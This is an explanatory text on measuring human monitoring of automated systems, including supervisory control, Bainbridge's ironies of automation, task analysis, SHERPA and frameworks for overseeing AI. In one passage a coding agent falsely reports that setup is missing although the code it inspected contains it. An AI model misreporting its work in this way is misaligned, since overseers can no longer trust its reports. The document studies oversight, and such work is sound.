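# Assessing how well people monitor automated systems: task analysis and performance measurement

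## What monitoring an automated system involves

Monitoring an automated system means watching a machine do a task and acting when the machine goes wrong. Airlines, power companies and armed forces have long given people this duty, and software firms now give it to people who use AI. Most research on how well people do it is in human factors, the study of the fit between people and equipment. The person on duty is called the monitor. A fault is any state, action or output of the automated system that the monitor should catch, and a watch is one continuous period of monitoring duty.

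Much depends on whether the monitor catches the faults. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems because some risks remain despite technical safeguards. But Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

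### Supervisory control

The usual account of the monitor's job goes back to Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and his idea of supervisory control. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) applies the term to everything a person does when working through a computer with a complex, partly automatic process. The term compares the person to an office supervisor, who gives staff general directions. The staff turn these into detailed actions and send back summaries of the results. In supervisory control, a computer does the staff's work. It reads the sensors, operates the valves or the rudder and continually corrects its own errors, while the person sets the goals and occasionally adjusts them.

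Sheridan and Hennessy divide the supervisor's work into a cycle of five steps: planning what the computer should do, instructing it, monitoring it, intervening when necessary, and learning from the experience to plan better. They count small corrections, such as adjusting the target temperature of an automatic controller, as monitoring. Intervening means interrupting the automatic loop to stop a task, start another or take emergency action by hand. Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, adds discovering that the computer has failed or finished as a function between monitoring and intervening. A short essay by Sheridan, in *Automation*, puts the diagnosis of problems in the same place. Both additions are mental work that an observer can see very little of.

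In manual control, by contrast, the work gives the person a reason to look. A driver who is steering sees the car drift, corrects it and sees the result. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) observed that people who run a plant by hand notice odd behaviour in the variables they use for control, but may be poor at noticing it in the others. Someone who only monitors uses none of the variables for control, and so may be poor at noticing odd behaviour in any of them.

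Inspecting finished products is more like monitoring. An inspector also searches for rare defects, and *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of research on sustained attention, lists industrial quality control among the jobs that depend on it. But a finished product no longer changes, so the inspector can usually compare it with a standard, look again and put it aside. Someone monitoring an automated system has to think while the process continues.

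People who use AI agents often have a different job, which is to approve single actions. An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that carries out many steps of a task by itself. Many agents ask the user's permission before a step, which tells the user when to look and what to look at. The answers can become automatic. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of these requests, although the same users reject 39% of the agent's plans. Some users stop approving actions altogether. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes a study by Anthropic in which experienced users let the agent run for long periods without approving each step, yet interrupted it more often. These users were now monitoring the agent and had to decide for themselves when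 to step in.

### Four monitors

*Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* describes an autopilot that can hold an altitude, fly to a given point and land the aircraft unaided. An airline pilot monitoring such a system compares the displays with what the aircraft should be doing and stays ready to fly it by hand.

The division of labour is more complex in the control room of a nuclear power plant. Sheridan and Hennessy explain that electronic safeguards respond to extreme abnormalities by inserting control rods or injecting coolant. The operator then takes the follow-up actions, and also handles the less threatening, more ambiguous failures from start to finish.

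The driver of a partially automated car has the least time to respond of the four. The driver supervises while the car controls its own path, and may have only a few seconds to react to a hazard ahead.

The fourth monitor oversees an AI agent. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) takes its main example from a recorded session in which a coding agent worked on a set of Java tools for Microsoft's Azure cloud service. The agent looked for a script in the wrong location and failed to read it, although an earlier search had found the right one. Later it reported that a piece of setup was missing, although the source code it had inspected contained it. A person overseeing the session would have had to spot these two errors among everything else the agent produced. According to Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, this output includes the agent's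 written reasoning, its choice of tools, its changing plans and the content it writes, and it arrives faster than a person can properly review it.

Agents are difficult to monitor partly because of their speed and partly because it can be unclear what counts as a fault. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) points out that Sheridan's framework was developed around physical systems with a clear ground truth. An altimeter can show whether an autopilot has held its altitude, but whether an edit to a program is a fault may depend on what the user wanted, which the user may never have spelled out.

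### From looking to intervening

Catching a fault in any automated system takes five steps. The person monitoring it looks where evidence of the fault appears, detects that evidence, interprets it, decides whether to act, and intervenes. Gaube and colleagues describe the oversight of AI similarly, with overseers attending to cues, noticing them and interpreting them until the evidence warrants a response. Failure at any one step is enough to leave the fault uncorrected, and an observer may not be able to tell that a step has failed.

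Monitoring involves choosing where to look. A pilot can look at the instrument panel for an entire watch and still neglect the instrument that matters. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reviews laboratory studies in which people favoured the parts of a display where signals were most likely to appear. This strategy is sensible, but it means that a fault in an unlikely place may go unseen.

Detecting a change is separate from looking at the display, because an operator can look at a reading without registering it. Bainbridge pointed out that people can also write down numbers without noticing what they are. Control-room operators were traditionally made to log readings to keep them attentive to a steady process, but even an accurate log doesn't show that they noticed the values. Some faults would escape even a fully attentive operator, because an automatic controller can compensate for a developing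 failure and hold the readings steady until the failure can no longer be controlled. An assessor should be slow to blame the operator for such a miss, since it reflects a weakness in the display and the controller.

A driver can see a hazard and still fail to interpret it correctly. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor and colleagues (2018) had people supervise highly reliable automation on a test track until they met an obstacle, either a car or a bag. Of the 76 drivers, 21 crashed while looking at the obstacle, so eye tracking would have recorded them as attentive. Neither reminders nor explicit instructions about the system's limits and the driver's duties prevented these crashes. The researchers attributed them to mistaken expectations, because the drivers saw the obstacle but did not grasp that they needed to act.

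A monitor can understand the situation correctly and still choose badly. Suppose the person overseeing the coding agent sees the failed read and understands that the agent has overlooked something it had already found. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* gives three options at that point: take control, check the agent's later claims more carefully, or let the work continue. Letting it continue with no extra checking is defensible if only the failed read is considered, since that does almost no harm, but it is a poor decision for the session as a whole because the false report of missing setup will now reach someone who has no plan to verify it.

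Finally, the intervention has to work. Bainbridge contrasts experienced plant operators, who bring a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, with inexperienced ones, who make it swing back and forth around the target. An expert who has only watched for a long time may have become inexperienced again. Such an operator takes over promptly and takes many actions, but makes matters worse. Other monitors know what to do but lack the authority to do it, or find that no workable remedy is left. Gaube and colleagues treat the overseer's capability and the existence of an effective intervention as separate conditions.

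### Hits, misses and time

An assessor scores a monitor by comparing the monitor's reports with the actual state of the system. Reporting a real fault is a hit, and failing to report one is a miss. Reporting a fault that does not exist is a false alarm, and leaving a properly running system alone is a correct rejection. The score must include both misses and false alarms, because a monitor who halts the machine every minute will miss hardly any faults but raise many false alarms. A monitor may miss a fault because they could not tell it from normal running, or because they suspected something but held back for lack of evidence.

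The base rate is the share of events that are faults. It is low in a well-built system, which makes simple accuracy a misleading measure. If an agent takes 1,000 actions in a day and five of them are faults, a person who approves everything unread will be right 995 times but miss all five faults. For the same reason, the 97% approval rate in Claude Code does not by itself show that users are careless, because 97% of the requests may have been harmless.

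Measuring how many dangerous requests people let through requires knowing which requests are dangerous. Anthropic had a research vendor show each of 1,053 paid testers a single clearly dangerous command during a coding session. The testers refused it 143 times, a hit rate of 13.6%. They caught about 17% of the commands shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more earlier requests. These are the company's own figures, from an article supporting the replacement of human approval with an automatic check, and the testers worked in a practice environment where they had no projects of their own to protect. The article also doesn't include how often the testers refused harmless commands. The result is still hard to dismiss, because the testers were shown the dangerous command directly and asked for a decision.

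A hit can also come too late to be useful. Detection latency is the time from the onset of a fault to the monitor's response, and how much is tolerable depends on the process. Bainbridge thought manual shutdown workable where a plant can safely keep running for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. For failures that develop within seconds, as they can in a pressurised-water nuclear reactor, she wanted a reliable automatic response. Latency is measured from the onset of the fault, whether or not an alarm has sounded, so if a controller masks a failure, the monitor loses time to respond before knowing there is a problem. Mitchell and colleagues note that the consequences of an AI agent's error can cascade through a plan of many steps, so the fault may have begun long before the monitor notices its effects.

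### Bainbridge's irony

People monitor automated systems largely because monitoring is left over after other tasks have been automated. In Bainbridge's account, a designer who considers operators unreliable automates whatever can be automated and leaves them the tasks that the designer could not think how to automate. These notably include checking that the automatic system is working and taking over when it is not. The irony she identifies is that automation gives people a monitoring task they do poorly and erodes the skill they need when they find a fault.

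Citing laboratory studies of attention, Bainbridge argued that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. This is too strong as a general law. *Vigilance and Target Detection* calls the fall in detection over a watch the most common finding in the field, but it also cites experiments with complex displays in which detection fell little or not at all over several hours. Bainbridge's other argument does not depend on lapses of attention. A computer may weigh more factors than a person can, and do it faster, so the person cannot check its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. If the owners installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear how far the person's judgement of the results can be trusted.

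Operators who only monitor a plant lose the skills needed to run it. Fine manual control deteriorates without practice, and knowledge of how the plant behaves becomes harder to recall when nobody uses it. Classroom teaching is a weak substitute for running the plant and seeing the results. A monitor who suddenly has to take over also lacks a current picture of the process, which takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get the feel of the process. She feared that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would never acquire. She described the remaining job as "very boring but very responsible". At one plant she knew of, operators switched the process back to manual during the night shift unless managers were present.

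*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* describes what researchers call the automation conundrum, in which the more reliable a system becomes, the less likely its supervisor is to notice critical information and step in effectively. Part of the reason may be complacency, which means checking a system less often than its reliability and the consequences of a miss warrant. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

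Bainbridge's short discussion paper relied on other people's experiments and her knowledge of industrial plants, and she did not test the irony as a whole. Her argument has still held up well. Strauch, in *Ironies of Automation*, a later assessment that borrows her title, credits her with foreseeing concerns that later caused incidents and accidents. Mitchell and colleagues extend the argument to AI agents and claim that overseeing them degrades the overseer. Theirs is a position paper that relies partly on developers' self-reports, and they describe the evidence as still emerging. The irony is also more serious in some settings than in others. Where a system can be shut down simply and cheaply, Bainbridge accepted automatic shutdown, which removes much of the takeover problem, but an aircraft in flight cannot be shut down this way.

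An assessor therefore has to find out case by case how poorly placed a person is to monitor a system. This means asking what the task demands, how well the person meets those demands, and what should change as a result. On the test track, drivers had to recognise in time that it was up to them to avoid the obstacle, but 21 of the 76 looked straight at it and hit it. Victor and colleagues concluded that designers should either build automation that does not rely on the driver, or make it unmistakable to drivers that the car is only assisting them.

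## Breaking the monitoring task into steps

To judge how well someone monitors a system, an assessor first has to establish what the job involves. The usual tool is task analysis, a systematic description of what a person must do, know and decide to reach a goal. Its best-known form is hierarchical task analysis, which the psychologists John Annett and Keith Duncan published in 1967. *Hierarchical Task Analysis* (Annett, 2003) traces the method to the training of operators in steel and petrochemical plants, where automation had made the work less physical and more mental. Time-and-motion study, the standard method for half a century, suited jobs made up of repeated movements but was little help when the operator mostly watched and thought. By the time Stanton (2006) reviewed the method in *Hierarchical task analysis*, analysts were also using it to design interfaces, divide work between people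 and machines, predict errors and assess workload.

### Goals, operations and plans

The analyst begins with goals, because people can reach the same goal by different actions, and a list of actions leaves out what they are for. A goal is a state of affairs that someone could verify, such as "the aircraft is on the runway centreline", whereas "watch the instruments" is an action. The analyst divides the overall goal into sub-goals and divides these again, numbering the whole task 0, its main parts 1 and 2, and the parts of 1 as 1.1 and 1.2. Sub-goals at one level must not overlap, and together they must cover everything the goal above them requires.

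Each goal belongs to an operation, which consists of an input, an action and feedback. The input is the circumstance that makes the goal active, and the feedback shows that the person has reached the goal. This structure comes from a theory of behaviour that Miller, Galanter and Pribram published in 1960. In its classic example, a carpenter tests whether a nail is flush with the wood, hits it if it isn't, tests again, and stops when it is. A person monitoring an automated system mostly tests without acting. For example, a pilot reads the airspeed, finds it correct and does nothing, so an observer has no action to record.

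Huddlestone and Stanton (2016), in *New graphical and text-based notations for representing task decomposition hierarchies*, describe a plan as the order of operations and the conditions that start and end them. Some plans are fixed sequences, and some are rules of the form "if x, do this; if y, do that". Others require a person or team to pursue several goals at once, and monitoring depends heavily on plans of this kind. Annett gives the example of a warship's team protecting a troopship from submarines. To identify threats, the team must continuously scan every source of information while classifying what it finds.

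Analysts often leave the plans out. Huddlestone and Stanton cite a survey of some 90 task analyses from the defence and nuclear industries. Half of the military reports included a hierarchical analysis, but only a minority had plans. Most of the nuclear reports had them. Beginners with a few hours' training also omit plans, often writing one for the top level and none below it. This is a serious problem in an analysis of monitoring because, without a plan, "check the airspeed" and "check the descent path" look like items to tick off once each, but the pilot has to keep doing both until the aircraft lands.

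### When to stop dividing

An analyst could keep dividing operations indefinitely. Annett and Duncan's rule is to stop when the probability of failure multiplied by its cost, *p* × *c*, is acceptably low. Suppose pilots overlook a wrong flap setting on one approach in 100,000, at an average cost of $10 million. The expected loss is $100 per approach, which may justify a closer look at how they check the flaps. If they misdial a radio frequency on one approach in 100 and the delay costs a dollar, the expected loss is one cent per approach, and the analyst can stop.

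Annett also gives a statistical reason for concentrating on the largest sources of error. When errors are independent, their variances add up, and each variance grows with the square of the error. If a radio beam typically puts an aircraft 4 metres off the centreline and the autopilot adds an error of 1 metre, the variances are 16 and 1, for a total of 17. Halving the beam's error reduces the total to 5, while eliminating the autopilot's error reduces it only to 16.

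The stop rule needs care when applied to a monitoring step, because *p* is then the base rate of the fault multiplied by the chance that the monitor misses it. If a fault occurs on one approach in a million and pilots miss it half the time, *p* is one in two million. That figure is reassuringly low because the machine is reliable, not because the pilots monitor well. An analyst should therefore record the base rate and the miss rate separately, even if the miss rate is only a rough estimate.

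Annett's full procedure has seven steps. The analyst decides what the analysis is for, agrees on goals and measures of success with the people concerned, chooses sources of information, drafts the breakdown and takes it back to those people for correction. The analyst then identifies the operations that fail the *p* × *c* test, and proposes and tests explanations for the failures. Direct observation may reveal little about the uncommon events that a monitor is there to catch. Annett suggests starting by interviewing experts about failures, and asking what might happen as well as what should happen.

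### An automatic landing in eight rows

In an ordinary task table, the analyst might enter the goal, the measure of success and the plan for each operation. A table for monitoring also needs the quantity watched, where it appears, its expected value and the tolerance, which together make up the monitor's test. It also needs how often to look and the time left to act, which determine whether the test can come soon enough, and the cost of a miss, which is the *c* in the stop rule.

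In *Using SHERPA to Predict Design-Induced Error on the Flight Deck*, Harris, Stanton and colleagues analysed an automatic approach to New Orleans in a modern airliner. They divided the crew's work into 22 subtasks under three headings: setting up for the approach, lining up with the runway and preparing the aircraft for landing. The table below covers similar work but focuses on what the monitoring pilot has to notice. Its numbers are for an invented aircraft, and an airline's analyst would take the real ones from manuals and flight data.

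The aircraft follows two radio beams. The localiser marks the runway's centreline, and the glideslope marks a descent path of three degrees. At 140 knots the aircraft travels 236 feet a second and descends about 12.4 feet a second (236 × tan 3°). At that rate, it would reach the ground 81 seconds after passing 1,000 feet, 16 seconds after 200 feet and 4 seconds after 50 feet.

The overall goal, numbered 0, is a safe landing or an approach broken off in time. Plan 0 is to do operation 1, then operations 2 and 3 together until touchdown. If a reading goes out of tolerance below 1,000 feet, the crew does operation 4, which is to break off the approach and climb away. Operation 4 is an intervention, so it has no row in the table.

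| Sub-goal | Quantity watched | Where it appears | Expected value | Tolerance | How often to look | Time left to act | Cost of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Approach mode is armed | Autopilot mode | Mode line above the flight display | Both beams armed | None | After pressing the button, then as the autopilot picks up each beam | 40 s (2 nautical miles from the localiser at 180 knots) | Aircraft flies across the centreline, perhaps towards other traffic |
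| 2.1 Aircraft is on the centreline | Sideways deviation | Localiser scale | Centred | Half a scale mark | Every 5 s | 16 s if the drift starts at 200 ft | Touchdown beside the runway |
| 2.2 Aircraft is on the descent path | Vertical deviation | Glideslope scale | Centred | One scale mark | Every 5 s | 16 s if the drift starts at 200 ft | Touchdown short of the runway or too far along it |
| 2.3 Airspeed is correct | Airspeed | Speed scale | 140 knots | 5 below to 10 above | Every 5 s | 20 s (from 135 knots to the stall warning at 115, losing 1 knot a second) | Stall close to the ground |
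| 2.4 Descent is steady | Rate of descent | Vertical speed scale | 740 ft a minute | Up to 1,000 | Every 5 s | 40 s from 1,000 ft, at 1,500 ft a minute | Impact before the runway |
| 3.1 Landing gear is down | Position of the wheels | Three lights | All green | None | After moving the lever, again at 1,000 ft | 81 s from 1,000 ft | Landing without wheels |
| 3.2 Flaps are set | Flap position | Flap indicator | Landing setting | None | After moving the lever, again at 1,000 ft | 81 s from 1,000 ft | Too little lift at landing speed |
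| 3.3 Nose rises before touchdown | Nose angle and height | Flight display | Nose starts to rise at 50 ft | None | Continuously below 100 ft | 4 s from 50 ft | Impact at the full rate of descent |

The timing columns reveal problems that a plain list of steps would not. In row 3.3, for example, the pilot has four seconds to see that the nose has not risen, understand why that matters and pull back. A pilot who is looking elsewhere at 50 feet has almost no chance of doing this in time, so a designer should hesitate to rely on a person for this step.

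The other problem is that rows that are reasonable individually may together be too much for one person. The analyst can check this by reading the rows together with the plan. Sub-goals 2.1 to 2.4 each require a look every five seconds. If a look takes one second, these four readings take up four of every five seconds, leaving the pilot one second for the landing gear, the flaps and the radio. How often a pilot needs to look at each reading is a separate calculation, but the interval between looks must at least be shorter than the time left to act.

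### Predicting errors with SHERPA

*Hierarchical Task Analysis*, a guide from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), lists as disadvantages that the method is primarily descriptive and doesn't usually lead directly to design solutions. Annett would dispute "descriptive", since he defines analysis as a search for sources of failure and their remedies. But he acknowledges that the method includes no list of error types or ready-made solutions, and that the analyst has to supply both.

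SHERPA, the Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach, provides the error types. An analyst classifies each step at the bottom of the hierarchy as action, retrieval of information, checking, selection or communication. Checking includes looking for an allergy wristband on a patient, as in *Human reliability analysis of bronchoscope-assisted percutaneous dilatational tracheostomy*, a study of a procedure for opening a patient's airway. Each class has its own list of possible errors, and the analyst selects those that are credible for the step. For each one, the analyst records the consequence, any later step at which someone could recover from it, the probability, the criticality and a possible remedy.

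The six checking errors are omitting a check, leaving it incomplete, doing it at the wrong time, doing the right check on the wrong object, doing the wrong check on the right object, and doing the wrong check on the wrong object. The next table applies three of them to rows 1.1 and 2.3 of the landing. Its ratings are guesses for illustration. In a real analysis, they would come from people who know the work, such as the seven participants who met in three focus groups for *Predicting dispensing errors in community pharmacies*.

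| Step | Checking error | What the pilot does | Consequence | Recovery | Probability / criticality | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Approach mode | Check omitted | Presses the button and looks away | Aircraft may fly across the centreline | At 2.1 | Medium / high | Both pilots read the mode aloud |
| 1.1 Approach mode | Check incomplete | Sees that the localiser is armed and does not read on | Aircraft may line up but never start down | At 2.2 | Medium / medium | Pilots name both beams |
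| 1.1 Approach mode | Right check on the wrong object | Looks at the lit button instead of the mode line | Pilot mistakes the request for the mode in force | At 2.1 | Medium / high | Light the button only once the mode is armed |
| 2.3 Airspeed | Check omitted | Looks outside for the runway for 20 s | Speed may fall to the stall warning | Stall warning | Medium / high | Earlier low-speed alert |
| 2.3 Airspeed | Check incomplete | Reads the speed but not its direction | 137 knots and falling passes as normal | Next look | High / medium | Show the trend beside the number |
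| 2.3 Airspeed | Right check on the wrong object | Reads the target speed instead of the actual speed | Pilot sees 140 knots whatever the aircraft does | Stall warning | Low / high | Make the two numbers look different |

The last row deserves the most attention because checking more often would not correct the error. A pilot who skips one look at the airspeed can recover on the next, but a pilot who reads the target speed instead will find it correct every time.

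Harris and colleagues tested SHERPA's predictions against pilots' experience. They trained eight graduate engineering participants in the method, gave them the analysis of the automatic landing and photographs of the controls, and asked which errors pilots might make. Separately, 46 pilots at British airlines answered a questionnaire about errors they had made, or knew a colleague had made, in the same aircraft. The pilots reported 57 types of error. Together, the participants predicted 52 of these, and only four of their predictions matched no reported error.

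Individual analysts scored an average of about 0.6 on a validity measure combining hits and false alarms, which Harris and colleagues place towards the lower end of acceptable. Pooling the predictions of all eight analysts raised the score to about 0.9. When the analysts repeated the exercise four weeks later, their two sets of predictions correlated at about 0.7. An organisation that assigns a single newcomer to do the analysis should therefore expect gaps. In *Predicting pilot error*, Stanton, Salmon and colleagues also recommend using several analysts and several methods, although in their comparison a newer method, the Human Error Template, was the most accurate when used alone.

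The questionnaire gives another reason for caution when the job is monitoring. Harris and colleagues drew much of it from the same task analysis that they gave the participants, so an error missing from that analysis was less likely to appear in either the participants' predictions or the questionnaire. Only three of the 70 questions came under headings that name a check, such as checking that the approach mode is engaged. Most of the others concerned controls and settings like the flaps, the speed brake and the altitude. The study is decent evidence that SHERPA can predict slips in operating an aircraft, but much weaker evidence that it can predict slips in monitoring one.

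### A framework for overseeing AI

A hierarchical analysis usually follows one person or team through a task. But when an organisation uses AI, several people may share the oversight without working together. One person corrects single outputs, another looks for trends over months, and a third answers to a regulator. Gaube and colleagues designed their framework for this situation. It grew out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues report in *Challenges of Human Oversight* that specialists in AI, psychology, law and other fields spent several days there working on the problem.

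The framework has a task layer and an oversight layer. The task layer contains the task itself, the AI system, any people who use it and the organisation around them. The oversight layer contains the job of overseeing, its supporting technology, the people who do it and their organisation. If an AI tool looks for bleeding in brain scans, the radiologists who use it belong to the task layer. A senior radiologist who audits their diagnoses belongs to the oversight layer, as does a safety officer who watches for a decline in the tool's accuracy. These are roles, so one person can hold several. For example, a radiologist who overrides the tool on a scan is both using it and overseeing it.

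Overseers work in a loop in which they monitor the task, assess the risk, decide what to do, intervene, and then monitor the effects. Like the model of the carpenter and the nail, this one treats behaviour as a feedback loop that compares the present state with a goal. Gaube and colleagues want organisations to describe the oversight loop separately for real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight of patterns across many cases, and compliance oversight of legal and contractual duties.

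Their template turns the framework into a form. Teams of co-authors filled it in for four cases:

- **Hiring.** An AI system scores recorded job interviews. A hiring manager checks the sound quality and the transcript for each applicant, while a technician compares scores across groups. Writing down the roles revealed that two designated overseers might each leave a problem to the other.
- **Air traffic control.** Controllers can accept, override or modify a recommendation, seek verification, switch off a function or escalate the problem. The entry names unclear responsibilities between controllers and supervisors as a way for oversight to fail.
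- **Insulin delivery.** The overseer is usually the patient, who compares the device's dosing with symptoms such as shakiness or sweating.
- **Medical diagnosis.** Radiologists compare the tool's output with the scan, the patient's history and their own judgement, often under time pressure.

These trials show that experts can complete the form and learn something from doing so, but not that two teams would describe the same system alike or that oversight improves afterwards. The co-authors applied their own template and deliberately left the four cases at different levels of detail.

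The template and the landing table omit different things. An airline using the template for the landing would have to write down who may order the crew to break off an approach, who looks for repeated deviations across the fleet, and how the warning systems themselves might fail. The table's eight rows include none of that. The template, however, has no field for the time left to act. Its monitoring part has fields for signals, interpretation and frequency, and a team could enter tolerances under "decision thresholds" and likely mistakes under "risks", but the template doesn't require an entry for each reading or step.

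In the insulin case, the entry for frequency describes monitoring as "continuous and real-time" and then as happening several times an hour, which are very different duties. Whether a few checks an hour are enough depends on how quickly the patient's blood sugar can become dangerous, and someone would have to find that out to fill in a time-left column. Gaube and colleagues do note in their discussion that a short delay between a warning sign and a failure limits what an overseer can do. An organisation would do well to use their template to decide who is responsible for what, and then write a hierarchical table for each person who has to catch faults as they happen.

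### What the list leaves out

Even a detailed table can omit cues that a monitor uses to recognize that something is wrong. Suppose the automatic throttle fails during the landing and leaves the engines idling. The autopilot raises the nose to stay on the glideslope, and the aircraft begins to slow. At 137 knots every reading in group 2 is still within tolerance, because the autopilot is masking the failure in the way Bainbridge described. An experienced pilot may already be uneasy because the engines are too quiet and the nose is too high. But the table has no row for engine sound, and it includes nose angle only for the moments just before touchdown.

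Annett came across a real case of this kind. Skilled operators were unsure which cues they used to reach an important decision, so investigators blocked certain sources of information and found that the operators were relying, without knowing it, on the sound of the machinery rather than the sight of the product. An analyst who had only interviewed the operators could easily have entered "look at the product" as the input. The table would have had no overlaps or gaps, and the operators would have approved it. If the plant had then moved them into a soundproof control room, they would have lost the cue they depended on, even though the steps in the table would have stayed the same.

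Continuous watching is also hard to divide into steps with a beginning and an end. In their air traffic control case, Gaube and colleagues write that oversight "is not a discrete check but is woven into the ongoing work of controlling". A controller may notice one odd prediction, then an alert that makes no sense, and gradually come to distrust the system. SHERPA has the same difficulty. An analyst can easily tell when a pilot has omitted a check of the landing gear, but can call a continuous check "omitted" only after specifying how long a gap between looks is too long. None of SHERPA's six checking errors describes the test-track drivers who crashed, because those drivers were looking at the right object at the right time.

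Any analyst who has heard of a throttle failure will add the missing rows for thrust and nose angle to the landing table. But analysts can add rows only for failures that someone has already thought of, and a person is on duty partly to catch the others. Annett argues that hierarchical analysis does make room for thinking, because a plan that contains a decision implies that the operator has the knowledge to make it. That is true, but the plan shows only where knowledge is necessary, not what the operator has to know. *Cognitive task analysis: a review* (2006) similarly finds traditional task analysis sufficient for physical steps and often inadequate for the mental processes behind them.

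Analysts can make up for some of this by combining methods. In *Hierarchical task analysis vs. cognitive work analysis*, Salmon, Jenkins and colleagues (2010) compared the hierarchical method with one that maps the constraints on people's work instead of listing their steps. They found the results highly complementary and recommended using both. Analysts can also try Annett's experiment, and the landing table shows where. An airline could replay the throttle failure in a simulator, with the engine sound on for some crews and off for others, and measure how much speed the aircraft loses before each crew reacts.

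## Finding the knowledge and judgement that monitoring needs

A pilot who grows uneasy at 137 knots while every reading is still within tolerance knows something that the landing table leaves out. Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods for finding out what such an expert knows, what they notice and how they reach a judgement. Analysts interview experts, watch them work, or map the system the experts have to understand.

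The methods matter more as machines take over the physical work. Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) review control rooms against guidance called NUREG-0711. Task analysis is one of its 12 elements, but the third revision mentions cognitive task analysis only in passing.

### The critical decision method

In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues developed the critical decision method while studying how fire commanders make decisions. An analyst using the method interviews one expert about one real incident, and they go over the incident four times.

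The interviewer first asks for an incident in which the expert's judgement made a difference, and listens to the story without interrupting. The interviewer then retells it, and the two of them build a timeline and mark the decision points, where the expert's understanding changed or where they could have acted differently. Next, the interviewer asks what the expert saw and heard at each decision point, what they took it to mean, what they expected to happen and what else they considered doing. Finally, the interviewer asks hypothetical questions, such as whether louder engines would have changed what the expert noticed, or what a new first officer would have done.

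Suppose a pilot once caught the throttle failure early. The interview might reveal that the thrust levers usually move back and forth throughout an approach, and that this pilot noticed they had stopped. Nobody would include "levers not moving" in a list of steps, because the lack of movement means something only to someone who expects the levers to move. The method identifies both the cues and the expectations that give them meaning.

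It has a particular weakness for monitoring, though. Experts can't describe faults they never noticed, so the incidents they volunteer will mostly be ones that somebody caught. An analyst can use recordings to ask about missed faults, but by then the expert knows how the incident ended and may remember being more suspicious than they were.

### Goal-directed task analysis

Goal-directed task analysis covers the whole job instead of a single incident. The engineer Mica Endsley developed it to identify what people need for situation awareness, which means perceiving what matters in a situation, understanding it and predicting what will happen next.

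The analyst interviews experts about their goals and arranges these in a hierarchy. The analyst then lists the decisions each goal requires, worded as questions, and the information needed to answer each question, sorted into the three parts of situation awareness. Other experts then check the result. For example, one question under the goal of keeping a safe speed is whether the aircraft will still have enough speed at touchdown. To answer it, the pilot has to perceive the airspeed, thrust, nose angle and wind, understand whether the thrust is enough for this descent, and project when the speed will fall to the level that triggers the stall warning. An aircraft flying at 137 knots and losing one knot a second will reach that level in 22 seconds.

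The analyst deliberately ignores how people currently get the information, since the existing displays may not provide it. Su and Yurcik (2005), in *A Survey and Comparison of Human Monitoring of Complex Networks*, give an example from electricity grids. An operator whose screen shows only numbers has to read a value, look up its limits in a table, compare the two and work out the grid's state. A list of steps would record all of this as the task, whereas a goal-directed analysis would record that the operator needs to know how close the grid is to its limits. A screen could show this directly.

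Comparing the information people need with what a display shows can also explain why they ignore the display. *Control Room Monitoring of Process Conditions and Identification of Improvements to Darlington Monitoring Displays* describes a Canadian nuclear plant where staff did not use a set of screens meant for disturbances because the screens lacked the information they needed.

### Cognitive work analysis

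Both kinds of interview depend on what experts have encountered or can imagine. Cognitive work analysis instead starts from the system and the constraints on it. Jens Rasmussen and his colleagues developed it at Risø, a Danish national laboratory, and the engineer Kim Vicente later organised it into five phases, which cover the system, the control tasks, the strategies for doing them, the division of work and the skills people need. The best-known tools are the abstraction hierarchy, used in the first phase, and the decision ladder, used in the second.

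An abstraction hierarchy describes one system at five levels. For any entry, the level above gives the reason for it and the level below gives the means. A small version for the automatic landing might look like this:

| Level | Entries for the landing |
|---|---|
| Purpose | A safe landing |
| Balances and priorities | Enough energy, as height and speed, to reach the runway without a large excess |
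| Functions | Thrust, lift, drag, guidance |
| Equipment | Engines, automatic throttle, flaps, height sensors |
| Physical detail | Position of the thrust levers, nose angle, engine sound |

The throttle failure upsets the energy balance in the second row before any reading in the landing table leaves its tolerance. An aircraft's energy per unit of weight, expressed as a height, is *h* + *v*²/2*g*, where *h* is its height, *v* its speed and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. On a normal approach the speed is constant, so this total falls at the rate of descent, 12.4 feet a second. With the engines idling and the autopilot holding the descent path, the aircraft still descends at 12.4 feet a second, but it also slows by one knot (1.69 feet per second) every second. This slowing reduces the total by another (*v*/*g*) × 1.69 = (236/32.2) × 1.69 = 12.4 feet a second.

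The aircraft is therefore losing energy at twice the normal rate as soon as its speed begins to fall. The airspeed takes another five seconds to drop out of tolerance, and the glideslope scale never moves. A pilot couldn't act on a single second's reading, because gusts change the airspeed too. But the main advantage of the hierarchy over a list of steps is that the analyst finds this check without thinking of a throttle failure, since anything that takes energy from the aircraft disturbs the same balance.

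The decision ladder maps the judgement that monitoring needs. On the way up, a person notices that something needs attention, gathers information and works out what state the system is in. At the top, they weigh the consequences against their goals and choose a target state. On the way down, they choose a task, plan the steps and carry them out. Experts often skip steps, for instance by going straight from the stall warning to lowering the nose and adding thrust.

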